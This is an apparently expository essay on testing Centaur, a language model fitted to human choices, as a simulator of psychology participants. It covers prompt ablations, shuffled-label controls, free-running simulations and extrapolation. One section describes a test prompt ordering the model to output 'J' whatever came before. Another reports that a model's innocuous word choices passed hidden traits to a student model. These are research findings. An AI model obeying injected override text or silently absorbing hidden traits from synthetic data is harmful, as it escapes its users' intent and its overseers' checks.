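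A model could reach an NLL of 0.450 by using the payouts to predict repeated choices, because people stay with an option that pays, or by learning little more than how often people press the same key twice in a row. The NLL is the same either way, so researchers change the prompt and see which changes make the predictions worse.

### Removing the task

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) deleted the task from Centaur's prompts but kept the participants' choices. One task was a bandit with 30 options, in which neighbouring options have similar payouts. According to Oh and Gobet, who reconstructed the prompts, Xie and Zhu removed the purpose of the task, the explanation of the payouts and the payouts themselves, leaving the list of allowed answers, a marker for each new block and the choices. In another task, people make a numerical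 judgement from several cues, and removing the cues left little more than a string of numbers.

Centaur still predicted the choices better than the cognitive models. Xie and Zhu conclude that it may have learned a shortcut that doesn't depend on the task. In other tasks they did the opposite, keeping the task but removing the person's earlier choices. Centaur then underperformed, much as it had when Binz and colleagues did the same with gambles and delayed rewards.

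However, beating a cognitive model is a poor measure of how much Centaur lost. Oh and Gobet later ran Centaur on similar prompts. On the 30-option bandit, its NLL rose from 1.82 with the full text to 2.62 with the choices alone. Guessing scores 3.40, so Centaur kept about half of its gain over guessing, which was still enough to beat the cognitive model, at 2.76. On the cue task, its NLL rose from 1.14 to 1.94, and guessing scores 2.20, so Centaur kept about a quarter of its gain and roughly tied with the cognitive model, at 1.92. Centaur's performance relative to the cognitive models therefore depends a good deal on how weak those models were.

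### An order to answer J

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on four tasks, which they chose because Centaur fits people best on them. The tasks were the same bandit task and cue task, a gardening task in which people learn which trees to plant in two gardens, and a reward-learning task with several goals. Liu and Ding changed the prompts in three ways. The first version removed the instructions but kept the account of each round. The second kept only the bracketed choices. The third kept the account of each round but replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time the double angle brackets opened, whatever came before or after.

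Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks both without instructions and when told to answer J. With only the choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, because they expected a model that truly understands its task to fall to around chance level without the instructions or the context. But Centaur did best on every task with the intact text, and without instructions or with the false ones, it beat the untuned Llama on only two of the four tasks.

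The cognitive model for the gardening task does worse than a coin flip, so a model can beat it by guessing. When Oh and Gobet gave Centaur only the choice history for this task, it scored 0.69, the same as guessing, and still did much better than the cognitive model.

Centaur's good scores show that it did not follow the instruction to answer J. If a person presses J half the time and a model gives J a probability of 95%, the model's average NLL is 1.52, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by guessing evenly between two keys.

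Whether the model should have obeyed the instruction to answer J depends on what the model is for. The prompt also contained a record of someone who was plainly not obeying it. After twenty rounds in which a person accepts some trees and rejects others, a sensible forecaster would expect the person to continue doing so, whatever the instruction at the top of the prompt. In the cue task, the answers are numbers, so nobody could have answered J. The instruction also refers to characters and tokens, in wording unlike anything an experimenter would tell a participant.

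For a simulator, though, ignoring the instructions is a failure. A researcher trying out a new experiment often changes only the instructions, for example by telling people to be quick instead of accurate. In a simulation, there are no human choices from which the model could infer the changed behaviour. A cleaner test would give the model a changed but natural instruction and score only the first choice, when there are no earlier choices to follow.

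### Separating instructions, content and history

Oh and Gobet removed the parts of the prompt one after another. They distinguish four channels of information: the instructions, the stimuli up to and including the current one, the feedback so far, and the person's earlier choices. For each version of the prompt they calculate how much of the model's gain over guessing survives, a measure they call information retention:

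$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

$R$ is 1 if the model does as well after the change as before, 0 if it falls to chance, and negative if it does worse than chance. In the opening example, the repetition rule has an $R$ of 0.79. The table shows averages over eight fine-tuned models and 27 experiments, and uses the invented fishing task from earlier as an illustration.

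| Version | What the prompt contains | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Instructions, then "It is raining. You press M and catch 7 fish." | 1.00 |
| No instructions | The same rounds | 0.84 |
| Content masked | The allowed keys, then "There is some weather. You press M and catch some fish." | −0.12 |
| History only | The allowed keys, then "You press M." | −0.26 |

The new masked version keeps the layout of every round but removes what the participant saw and won. If a fitted model worked by recognising the layout and continuing the sequence of keys, masking should have little effect on its predictions. Instead, all eight models lost more than their whole gain. Oh and Gobet conclude that neither the choice history nor the layout is enough to explain the predictions. They attribute 76% of the total loss between the original and history-only versions to the content of stimuli and feedback.

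Removing the instructions worsens the fit only slightly, as Liu and Ding also found. This does not show that the models ignore the instructions, since the rounds contain much of the same information. For example, the line "You press M and catch 7 fish" is enough to suggest what the game is about.

### What the average hides

The scores for single tasks don't support the conclusion that a model with only the history is useless, although the averages of −0.12 and −0.26 suggest it. Oh and Gobet also ran Centaur on the altered prompts, and the table gives its NLL on six of the tasks. The last column is calculated from these rounded scores.

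| Task | Full text | No instructions | Content masked | History only | Guessing | Retention, history only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa gambling task (four decks of cards) | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| Gambles (choices13k) | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Bandit with 30 options | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.62 | 3.40 | 0.49 |
| Judgement from several cues | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.20 | 0.24 |
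| Choosing between two products | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| Two-step task with spaceships | 0.48 | 0.53 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 0.69 | −2.5 |

The first five rows make sense. People who draw from four decks of cards settle on favourites, so their past draws strongly predict the next one. In the product task, each question comes with new expert ratings, so the previous answer barely predicts the next.

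The two-step task has a different problem. In each round, the participant chooses either between spaceships V and X or between spaceships M and D. The masked prompt mentions only "spaceships", without identifying the pair, so the model has to divide its probability among four keys. Centaur scores 1.18, which is better than the 1.39 for guessing among four keys. But the retention formula uses 0.69, the score for guessing between the two ships the participant saw. The result is strongly negative because this baseline uses information about the available options that the masked prompt leaves out.

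The other versions of the two-step task have the same flaw, which probably also explains why Centaur's NLL rises from 0.50 to 2.07 in a learning task. A few such tasks greatly lower the mean. Over all 27 experiments, Centaur's mean retention from history alone is about −0.24, close to the smaller models' −0.26, but its median is about +0.24. With the content masked, its median is about 0.47.

In a typical task, Centaur loses about half of its gain when the content is removed, and keeps about a quarter when only the choices are left. This is still strong evidence that it does more than continue a sequence of keys, but it is far from showing that history is worthless. Some of what the models take from the content is just the list of available keys, which has little to do with how people decide. A better mask would hide the payouts and descriptions but leave the option names.

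The order of removal also matters, because when two parts of the input carry the same information, the loss appears only when the second is removed. Oh and Gobet removed the instructions first and then the content, so their 76% is the loss from removing the content after the instructions were already gone. They never removed the choice history while leaving everything else in place.

### Shuffling the earlier trials

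A model can depend on the content of a prompt and still use it wrongly, for example if its predictions change with the order of trials when that order is irrelevant. To test for this, Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials in a prompt 50 times for each prediction and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied.

In one experiment, 768 participants were shown three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. The experimenters drew each triplet independently and gave no feedback, so the order of earlier triplets carries no information. The fine-tuned models' predictions hardly changed when that order changed. This is the right result, but a model that ignored the earlier trials would also produce it.

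In the other, 1,295 participants chose between money now and money later. The amount offered depended on the person's previous answer, because the experimenters were searching for the point at which the person was indifferent. Shuffling the order did change the models' predictions. Oh and Gobet count this as a success too, arguing that shuffling produces a series of offers that the procedure could never have generated.

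The second result, the model's sensitivity to the order of earlier offers, is harder to interpret than the paper suggests. If a person's patience is stable, their answer to a given offer does not depend on the order of the earlier ones. All the earlier offers and answers are still in the prompt, so a model that used them to estimate patience would make the same prediction in any order. Sensitivity to order could mean that people's recent answers influence their next one. It could also mean that the model has learned how the experimenters' procedure for picking offers usually unfolds, which would be the kind of shortcut in dispute. Checking whether participants' recent answers do influence their next one would help to separate these explanations.

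### When the choice history is good evidence

Much of the dispute is about what score a good model should get without the task. Liu and Ding expected it to score at chance. But a person's past choices are legitimate evidence about that person, and psychologists use them whenever they estimate someone's learning rate or degree of caution. Anyone who has watched a participant take the safe gamble twenty times would predict that the participant will take it again.

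Past choices also contain information about the task. Someone who keeps pressing F in a bandit has probably found that F gives good rewards, so the key presses reveal something about the rewards even after a researcher has deleted the rewards from the data. A perfect model of human choice would therefore beat chance even if it were given only the past choices. In the opening example, the right baseline is 0.500, the score of the best predictor that has only the choice history. The task information adds a further 0.050, which may be the only part a psychologist cares about.

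The tests can also err in the other direction, because the altered prompts are unlike anything in the training data. No transcript in Psych-101 repeats "You find an outcome" round after round, so a collapse may partly reflect the model's difficulty with unfamiliar text. Oh and Gobet found signs of this in four experiments, where the models predicted better from the prompt with less text. On the Iowa gambling task, retention was 0.63 when only the instructions were removed, and 0.87 when the instructions were reduced to a list of keys and the content was masked as well. They suggest that a model may treat a placeholder such as "some points" as a real value, or treat the full rounds as belonging to the wrong task.

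Retraining would be a stronger test, and none of the three teams did it. A researcher would delete the stimuli and feedback from all the training transcripts, fine-tune the same base model on what is left, and compare it with a model trained on the full text. The history-only model would be tested on the same kind of transcript it was trained on, so its score would measure how well past choices alone predict the next one. The difference between the two scores would measure how much the stimuli and feedback add. The test is practical because a small model takes only a few hours to train.

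A small difference could mean either that the fitted model makes little use of the task, or that people's choices in that experiment are so regular that the task adds little once the history is known. It helps to analyse separately the trials where the history and the task predict different choices, such as those right after a surprising loss or when a new pair of options appears. The comparison is informative on these trials even if they are rare.

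### The replies

The public argument has been rather one-sided. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the Centaur team had not answered its questions before publication. The closest thing to a reply is the remark in the team's preprint that Centaur has to make inferences about the person. On that view, the model is supposed to use the history, but this does not explain why it should disregard a changed instruction.

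Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who took no part in either study, told Live Science that the wider programme "is not refuted", because the critics tested only four tasks and Centaur did best with intact text. But he thinks the critics have "done enough to shift the burden of proof". That seems fair for claims about understanding. For next-choice prediction, Oh and Gobet's 27 experiments have since provided much of the evidence needed.

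Ding told Live Science that the work was not meant to deny Centaur's value. Ding compares the model to a student who has learned tricks for an exam, and points out that such tricks go unnoticed when the test questions resemble the practice questions. Centaur's success with new participants therefore does not rule out such tricks, because new people in the same experiments have the same habits as the people whose data trained the model.

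The Live Science article describes the altered instruction as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. In the journal article, the instruction was to output J, and the scores measure agreement with participants' choices, correct or not. A model that had only learned correct answers would have done badly on many of these tasks.

### Other seeds and other base models

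Altering the prompts tests what information a trained model uses, but does not show where the patterns in its behaviour came from. A pattern that looks human may come from the base model or from chance events in training. To find the source, researchers can repeat the training with one part of it changed.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 cognitive biases in fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, using three random seeds for each combination. The seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of the adapters. To measure a bias, they compared a model's answers to two versions of a question. For anchoring, one version asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should be above 74%. The score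 runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the model's answers shift in the direction typical of people.

Models that shared a base model had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only fine-tuning data. Changing the random seed had a smaller effect, though it changed bias scores slightly more than scores for other abilities, such as factual knowledge. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main influence on the biases and that fine-tuning adjusts them.

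Their fine-tuning data were instructions and answers. Training directly on human choices may well override more of the base model's influence, but it does not override all of it. On the electric-shock task, which was new to all of Oh and Gobet's models, the five fine-tuned Qwen models scored between 3.27 and 3.36, and the three Llama models between 3.82 and 3.99. Centaur, which is also built on Llama, scored 3.80. The two families already differed before fine-tuning, possibly because they split numbers into tokens differently. Someone who tested only Centaur might have concluded that people's answers in this task are especially hard to predict.

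A lab that finds an interesting pattern in a fitted model should therefore look for it in a second model from another family, and with more than one seed. If the pattern disappears, it came from the first model. If it remains, the participants are a more likely source, but agreement between the two models isn't proof, because their base models were probably trained on much of the same text.

### Other wordings

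The evidence on prompt wording comes mostly from language models that researchers prompt to act as people, without fine-tuning them on choices. For example, *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) uses three models to simulate 224 profiles of people who inject drugs, each under two housing conditions. It then repeats the simulation with a paraphrased prompt and measures how often the two prompts produce the same result on whether housing raises an outcome, lowers it or makes no difference.

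| Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek v3.2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose | 49% | 100% | 32% |
| Public injecting | 100% | 75% | 99% |
| Number of injection partners | 71% | 91% | 35% |

No model was stable on all three outcomes, and the one that gave perfectly consistent answers on overdose did worst on public injecting. Testing the effect of wording on one outcome is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

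Simulating more people does not solve the problem. *Bias Cascade* (2026) examines whether groups of simulated people reproduce known social effects. Whether they did depended on the model and on small changes in wording. Increasing the number of simulated people by half, or doubling it, made no clear difference. One would expect this when every simulated person comes from the same model and prompt, because they all share the same error and it does not average out.

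Fine-tuning on transcripts might make a model less sensitive to wording, or might tie it to the style of the transcripts. Centaur still predicted choices well when a task's cover story used magic carpets instead of spaceships, which shows that it can handle new nouns. A fuller test would score the model's predictions for the same held-out participants several times, with paraphrased instructions, different key letters and the options in a different order. Since the participants' choices stay the same, any change in the predictions comes from the format.

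### Shuffled choices

Fine-tuning on transcripts can teach a model how people's responses depend on the situation, but it also teaches the format, the available keys and how often people press each one. A shuffled-label control isolates the first of these. The researcher trains a second model on the same prompts and answers, but shuffles the answers across prompts, so whatever this model learns cannot come from the link between a situation and the response to it.

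In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) ran a careful version of this control on a language model's choices. They trained a small Qwen model to write better code, then had it choose between two ordinary words, such as "tie" and "jacket", in thousands of prompts unrelated to code. They had picked prompts on which the original model was almost indifferent between the two words. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on 5,664 of the code-trained model's one-word choices.

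The copy scored 51.2% on a coding test. Control copies, trained on the same words assigned to other prompts, scored 45.9%, a difference of 5.3 points (95% interval 1.2 to 9.6). Each word appeared equally often in both sets of training data, so the gain must come from how the words were paired with prompts. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with five newly trained teachers and three seeds for each, and the difference was positive in all 15 cases. It also held when they used adapters of rank 16, 32 and 64 and when they trained all the weights.

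The result also points to a risk in training on synthetic data. Choices made by a language model can pass on features of that model that nobody would notice by reading the choices, at least to a model with the same ancestor. A model fitted to simulated participants may therefore pick up these features along with the simulated behaviour.

For human choices, the most useful shuffle would keep each person's sequence of key presses but pair it with someone else's stimuli and payouts. This preserves habits, such as repeating the last choice, and removes only the connection between the choices and the task. In the opening example, a model trained on the shuffled data should reach about 0.500, compared with 0.450 for the model trained on the real transcripts. A comparison with models trained on other kinds of data, like the one Oh and Gobet made, cannot show whether the fit comes from habits or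 from the choices' connection with the task.

### Recovering a known policy

The true policy behind human data is unknown, so a researcher can never be sure what a fitted model has missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating a participant, whose true policy they know for every trial. Namazova and colleagues simulated one using the learning model that keeps a running value for each option, with a learning rate of 0.5, $\beta$ of 2.5 and both starting values at 0.5. The simulated participant played a bandit whose better option gave a reward 80% of the time and whose other option gave one 20% of the time. The options swapped reward probabilities after 50 trials.

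These settings imply exact probabilities. After a win on the first trial, the value of the chosen option rises to 0.75, and the learner repeats the choice with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2.5\,(0.75 - 0.5)}} = 0.65$$

After a loss, the value falls to 0.25 and the probability of repeating is 0.35. A model that has recovered the policy should give similar figures, but one that has learned only a tendency to repeat will give the same probability of repeating after a win as after a loss.

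Centaur predicted this learner's choices better than Llama 3.1 70B did. The comparison somewhat overstates Centaur's advantage, because Namazova and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Llama, and post-training tends to make models worse at predicting people. A rule that only repeats the last choice also predicted reasonably well, although it ignores payouts. Centaur's good score is therefore weak evidence that it responds to payouts as the learner does, and its behaviour when it plays the task by itself gives more reason to doubt that it does.

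The test also doesn't check the training procedure, because nobody had trained Centaur on this learner's choices. A full recovery test fits the model to the artificial participant's choices and then checks whether the fitted model has learned the participant's policy. Plunkett and colleagues did this with the random preferences they taught GPT-4o, and Zhu and colleagues did it with the artificial participant that always chose the option with the higher expected value. In both studies each decision was independent of the others, so a tendency to repeat earlier choices could not be mistaken for learning.

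A version of this check for sequential tasks would need at least two artificial participants, one that learns from payouts and one that repeats its last choice 80% of the time regardless of the payout. The researcher would fine-tune the same base model separately on each participant's choices, with the settings used for human data. If the model trained on the repeating participant still predicts more repetition after a win than after a loss, its sensitivity to payouts comes from the base model or the training procedure, and the same sensitivity in a model fitted to human data is weak evidence that people respond to payouts.

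The comparison has to use the probabilities after selected histories, because the difference barely changes the NLL. On the learner's second choice, the average NLL is 0.647 for a model with exactly the right policy and 0.693 for one that ignores the payout and gives each option 50%.

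## Letting the model take the experiment by itself

In a free-running simulation, the prompt contains no human choices. The model reads the instructions and assigns a probability to each key, and a program draws one key at random according to those probabilities. A second program simulates the experiment and calculates the payout. The choice and the payout are added to the transcript, which is the only history the model has when it chooses again. After a hundred rounds, the transcript is a complete simulated session.

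*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), a proposal for automating psychological research, describes the data that Centaur generates as "often difficult to distinguish from human behavior", but other researchers have let Centaur play by itself and found sessions that are easy to tell from a person's.

### How a small error grows

Suppose that a person plays two slot machines, picks the better one 80% of the time and repeats their last choice 90% of the time. If their chance of leaving a machine depends only on which machine it is, these two figures determine it. Call the chance of leaving the better machine $a$ and the chance of leaving the worse one $b$. Moves in the two directions must balance, and together they must make up 10% of the choices:

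$$0.8a = 0.2b, \qquad 0.8a + 0.2b = 0.1$$

This gives $a = 0.0625$ and $b = 0.25$. The person stays on the better machine for 16 plays at a time on average, and on the worse one for 4.

The table compares this person's true policy with two simpler models. One repeats the last choice with probability 0.9, whichever machine it was. The other picks the better machine with probability 0.8, regardless of what came before.

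| Model | NLL on the person's choices | Picks the better machine when run alone | Switches when run alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True policy | 0.300 | 80% | 10% |
| Repeats with probability 0.9 | 0.325 | 50% | 10% |
| Always 80% for the better machine | 0.500 | 80% | 32% |

The repeating model is only 0.025 short of the best possible score, but when it generates choices by itself, it ends up choosing the better machine no more often than the other. It scores well because each prediction uses the person's actual last choice. The person chooses the better machine 80% of the time, so the model gives that machine an average probability of 74%. Without the person's record, each choice depends on the model's own last one. Starting from the same 80%, its share of better choices falls to 60% after five choices and 53% after ten, and ends up at 50%.

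The third model predicts far worse and switches three times as often as it should, but it gets the overall choice rate exactly right. Ranking models by NLL can therefore misjudge which ones simulate best, and a single summary statistic of the simulated sessions can miss a serious fault.

The program has to draw each choice at random from the model's probabilities. In the same example, if it always took the most likely key, even the true policy would never leave its first machine, because staying is always more likely than leaving. Simulated sessions also differ by chance, even though they all follow the same rule. Over 100 plays, the repeating model's share of better choices has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points between sessions. One run is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves, and variety between runs does not show that the model is simulating different kinds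 of people.

### What Centaur's makers simulated

Binz and colleagues agree that free-running simulation is a much stronger test than next-choice prediction, and they ran it on three tasks.

The first was the horizon task, the two-machine bandit with short and long games. Centaur earned 54.12 points on average (standard deviation 2.89) and people earned 52.78 (2.90). The team tested whether the two averages were equivalent, meaning less than 3 points apart, and found that they were (p = 0.02). That margin is generous, because 3 points is slightly more than one standard deviation among the human players. The actual difference of 1.34 points is nearly half a standard deviation, which psychologists would usually call a medium-sized effect. Centaur's preference for the machine it knew less about, called directed exploration, was also about as strong as people's.

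The second was the two-step task, which psychologists use to separate planning from habit. The player chooses between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes flies to the other one. Suppose a player takes ship V, lands on the planet that ship F usually reaches, and finds treasure. A habit-like ("model-free") learner takes V again, because V was followed by a reward. A planner ("model-based") switches to F, because F is more likely to reach that planet again. Binz and colleagues estimated how much the player relied on planning in each session. Some of Centaur's sessions looked like pure habit, some like pure planning, and some like a mixture. The distribution had two peaks, as it did for the human sessions.

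This would be an impressive result if the spread came from different strategies. The article shows the two distributions together but doesn't measure how closely they match. Estimates from single sessions are also noisy, so a useful control would be to simulate many sessions from one fixed policy that is half planning and half habit, and estimate the same quantity from each. If those estimates also bunch at the two ends, the peaks come largely from the estimation method.

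In the third task, players in four economic games predict the moves of either other people or an artificial agent with matched statistics. Centaur predicted the human moves with 64% accuracy and the artificial ones with 35%. Binz and colleagues say that this mirrors what the original study found in people, and they take it as a sign that Centaur is specifically human-like. But if each prediction was between two moves, guessing would score 50%, and a score of 35% would mean that Centaur systematically expected the wrong moves from the artificial agent. A useful check would be whether people make the same wrong predictions or merely find the agent hard to predict.

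### Reversals, horizons and card sorting

Namazova and colleagues looked for the effects that psychologists designed the tasks to reveal. In their acknowledgements, they thank Binz for advice on using and evaluating Centaur, so they are unlikely to have made a basic mistake in running the model.

One task was the bandit whose better machine changes after 50 of the 100 trials. The team ran each model 32 times. Centaur shifted only weakly towards the newly better machine, and its runs differed widely. In some, it settled on the initially better machine within a few trials and kept choosing it, even after that machine's chance of paying out fell from 80% to 20%. In others, it chose each machine between 40% and 60% of the time throughout, as if at random.

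The reference here is the simulated learner described earlier, whose choices Centaur had predicted well. No human played this version. But the learner's settings show how odd the stuck runs are. Its values always lie between 0 and 1, so with $\beta = 2.5$ it never gives either machine a probability above

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2.5}} = 0.92$$

It would therefore make 90 identical choices in a row in fewer than one in a thousand sessions. Namazova and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, people also changed machines within several trials of such a reversal.

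A feedback loop may explain the stuck runs. People often repeat themselves, so a fitted model learns to give a key a higher probability after a streak of it. People in the training transcripts usually had a reason for their streaks, such as a machine that kept paying, but a streak in a simulation can begin by chance and then sustain itself.

The assistant version of Llama had predicted the learner's choices less well than Centaur, but when it played alone, it switched more clearly to the machine that now paid. That doesn't make it a better model of people in general, because switching is good play, and a model can resemble people in this task by being competent at it.

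In the horizon task, Namazova and colleagues gave each simulated player the sequence of games that one of the 31 original participants had faced, which allows a direct comparison with human data. People explore more on their first free choice when they have six choices left than when they have one, and then pick the better machine more often as the game goes on. Centaur did not explore more on the first free choice of the long games, and its choices did not improve as much as people's did during those games.

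Binz and colleagues simulated the same task and found human-like rewards and exploration. Despite the apparent contradiction, both results can be true, because a model that explores a moderate amount in every game can match people's average exploration and earn a similar reward, even if it explores no more in long games than in short ones. A researcher who wants to know whether people explore more when they have more time would get the wrong answer from such a model.

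The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is absent from Centaur's training data. Psychologists count two kinds of error on this test: sticking with the old sorting rule after it changes, and abandoning the right rule after finding it. Centaur made many more errors of both kinds than people did. The team's small learning model came closer to human performance. The feedback loop does not explain the second kind of error, since a model that only repeated itself would not drop a correct rule.

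### The right average from a different way of learning

A model that gets an average right may still reach it by a process unlike the human one. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) showed this in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* with two small commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Neither had been fitted to human choices, so the study is evidence about how to test a simulation, not direct evidence about Centaur.

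The models and 110 people chose between two options 100 times and saw after each choice how many points both options had given. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points. The risky option gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 otherwise, an average loss of 0.1 points. In another task, a coin flip decided whether option A gave 6 points and B gave 0, or A gave 0 and B gave 9. The table compares people with Gemini when its prompt listed all earlier rounds.

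| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-loss task: chose the risky option | 74% | 71% |
| Rare-loss task: chose whatever had paid more in the last round | 81% | 67% |
| Coin-flip task: chose the better option, B | 61% | 65% |
| Coin-flip task: chose whatever had paid more in the last round | 88% | 58% |

Gemini's overall choice rates differ from people's by only 3 or 4 percentage points, but in both tasks it followed the last round much more closely than people did. A player who always chooses whichever option won the last round picks the risky option 90% of the time in the first task, because that option wins 90% of the rounds. That player seems to neglect rare losses, as people do, but is using only the last round's result.

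The trials after a 10-point loss show the difference most clearly. The models avoided the risky option on the next trial and returned to their usual rate of choosing it one trial later. People were most willing to take the risk three trials after the loss and became more cautious again long afterwards, as if they felt that another loss was due. People also tended to change options after any surprise, and none of the models did anything similar. When people had played safe and seen the risky option lose 10 points, 58% switched to it on the next trial, compared with 48% when it had won.

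### Memory and reaction times

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur lacks basic human limits and so behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. Bowers gives two examples in a comment on Deborah Mayo's blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026). In a short-term memory test, Centaur often recalled 256 digits correctly, whereas people manage about seven. In a reaction-time test, it gave correct responses with a stated time of one millisecond, or any other time the researchers requested.

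The memory result arises because the digits stay in the prompt, where a language model can copy them, whereas a person has to hold them in mind. Centaur's training data include people failing to recall lists of digits, but no experimenter gives participants 256 of them, so the model has no examples of people failing at that length. The reaction times are also numbers that the model writes as text, regardless of how long the computer takes to produce them.

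Bowers reports that *Nature*, which published the Centaur article, rejected the team's commentary. The editor wrote that Centaur's makers had acknowledged that it is not a theory, "nor should it be expected to replicate in extreme situations". Bowers answers that it is not extreme to expect a model of human short-term memory to have a limited short-term memory. A reviewer or editor at the journal *eLife* objected that the criticism depended on one result that could change with different training.

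The editor has a point about the length of the list, because a model could fail on 256 digits and still be useful for the lists of five to ten that researchers use. Measuring how Centaur's recall declines over that range would be more informative. But the Centaur article claims that the model can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in words, which includes recalling a long list of digits. The *eLife* objection is also a weak defence of the released model, because researchers who simulate participants with Centaur get its current behaviour.

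The model's lack of human memory limits could also matter outside memory tests. In a bandit task, the model can see every past payout, while people forget most of them or remember them imprecisely. Training on human choices can teach the model to act as if it had forgotten, at least in familiar tasks. But it may not do so in a new task where forgetting causes the effect under study.

### Conditions beyond the training range

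Digit recall is one case of a wider problem: researchers often want to simulate a condition more extreme than any they have data for. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) calls this extrapolation, in contrast to interpolation, which fills in cases between known ones. It gives the example of a sleep experiment in which people have lost no sleep, some sleep or a lot. A model trained on the first and last groups can predict the middle one because its description resembles both of theirs. If the training data leave out the group that lost the most sleep, a model that relies on resemblance predicts that this group will perform like the middle one.

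Schlegelmilch and Dome tested this with regressions on the embeddings of two small language models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Centaur's 2023 forerunner used the same method, but they did not test Centaur's own choices. In one dataset, people had rated the severity of 777 diseases from written descriptions. When they held back a random third of the diseases, predicted and actual ratings correlated at about 0.7. When they held back the most severe or the least severe third, the predictions were badly wrong and the average trend reversed.

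That test is harsher than most researchers face, because it holds out cases by their outcome, and a regression rarely predicts values far outside those it was fitted to. Holding out whole conditions would be closer to planning a new experiment. Still, the usual check, a random split, did not reveal the failure.

Their horizon task example is closer to the problem of simulation. The regression predicted 71.7% of held-back choices correctly but greatly exaggerated the difference between short and long games. When they extended the games beyond the trained length, the regression also failed to predict that people would choose the better machine more often with practice. So a regression can predict most individual choices correctly and still misestimate the effect the experiment measures, even before it has to play by itself.

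### Small changes in wording that change the meaning

A simulated participant has to respond to the meaning of a new condition, even when its wording is close to that of an old one. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested this with moral judgements. An earlier study had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of 30 of those scenarios by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. They then compared people's ratings with those of GPT and Llama models and Centaur.

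The table gives average ratings for four scenarios before and after the change. Negative numbers mean immoral and positive numbers mean moral.

| Original | Reworded | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him | ... to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closed the lift door on an elderly neighbour | ... on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
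| Pays debts before buying things for themselves | ... before buying food for their children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Copied a classmate's exam answers | Copied a classmate's notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

Over the first eight scenarios that Schröder and colleagues list, the change in wording moved people's average rating by 2.2 points and GPT-4o mini's by 0.5. GPT-4o mini's rating moved more than people's in the scenario about exam notes. But overall, the models, including Centaur, matched people less closely on the reworded scenarios.

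Some of the new sentences are strange enough to look like misprints, and a model might reasonably read "shave" as a misprint of "shame". That explanation doesn't apply to the parent who pays off debts before buying food. The model had no earlier human answers to guide it, as on the first trial of any simulation.

A researcher may care less about how closely simulated choices resemble human ones than about whether the simulation leads to correct conclusions. There is some encouraging evidence that it can. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro developed theories of choice from fifty experiments in which Centaur simulated the participants. Each experiment had 25 simulated participants, who made about 96 choices each. The paper then tests the theories on ten human experiments that were not used to develop them, and reports that theories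 from simulated data can generalise to people.

The test compared how often each theory and the participants chose option B from a given pair. A simulation can match this overall choice rate even if the order of its choices is unlike a person's. The result therefore gives more support for using Centaur to explore which options people prefer than for using it to study how they learn, where the failures in reversal and horizon tasks are most relevant.

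### Testing a simulation before relying on it

A researcher should choose the signature effects before running the model, because choosing them afterwards makes it too easy to report only the ones that came out well. Signature effects are the patterns that the task was designed to reveal, such as more exploration in long games or a change of machine after a reversal. It also helps to write down beforehand, for each effect, how large a difference from people would make the simulation useless for its purpose. Average reward is a poor choice of effect because many different policies earn about the same.

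The next step is to simulate whole sessions with the same length and instructions as the human ones. The program should generate payouts from the rules of the task, since the human record contains no payout for a choice the person didn't make. It should also log invalid answers. Horowitz and Plonsky let a model try again after an invalid answer and discarded any simulated player that failed seven times in a row. If many players drop out, the rest may make the model look better than it is.

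The researcher then runs the same analysis on the simulated and the human sessions. Three comparisons catch most of the faults described above:

- **Learning curves:** the share of better choices on each trial, which would reveal a model that never learns or never adapts to a reversal.
- **Switching:** how often the player changes options after a win, after a loss and several trials after a rare event. This separates a learner from a repeater and from a player who remembers only the last round.
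- **Variance between sessions:** a mixture of stuck runs and random ones can average out to a plausible curve, so the individual sessions need checking too. Sessions simulated from a single fixed policy show how much variation chance alone produces.

Comparing one half of the human sessions with the other shows how close a match the researcher can expect. A simple repeating model and a standard learning model are also worth running through the same analysis. If the repeating model passes, the comparisons are too lenient.

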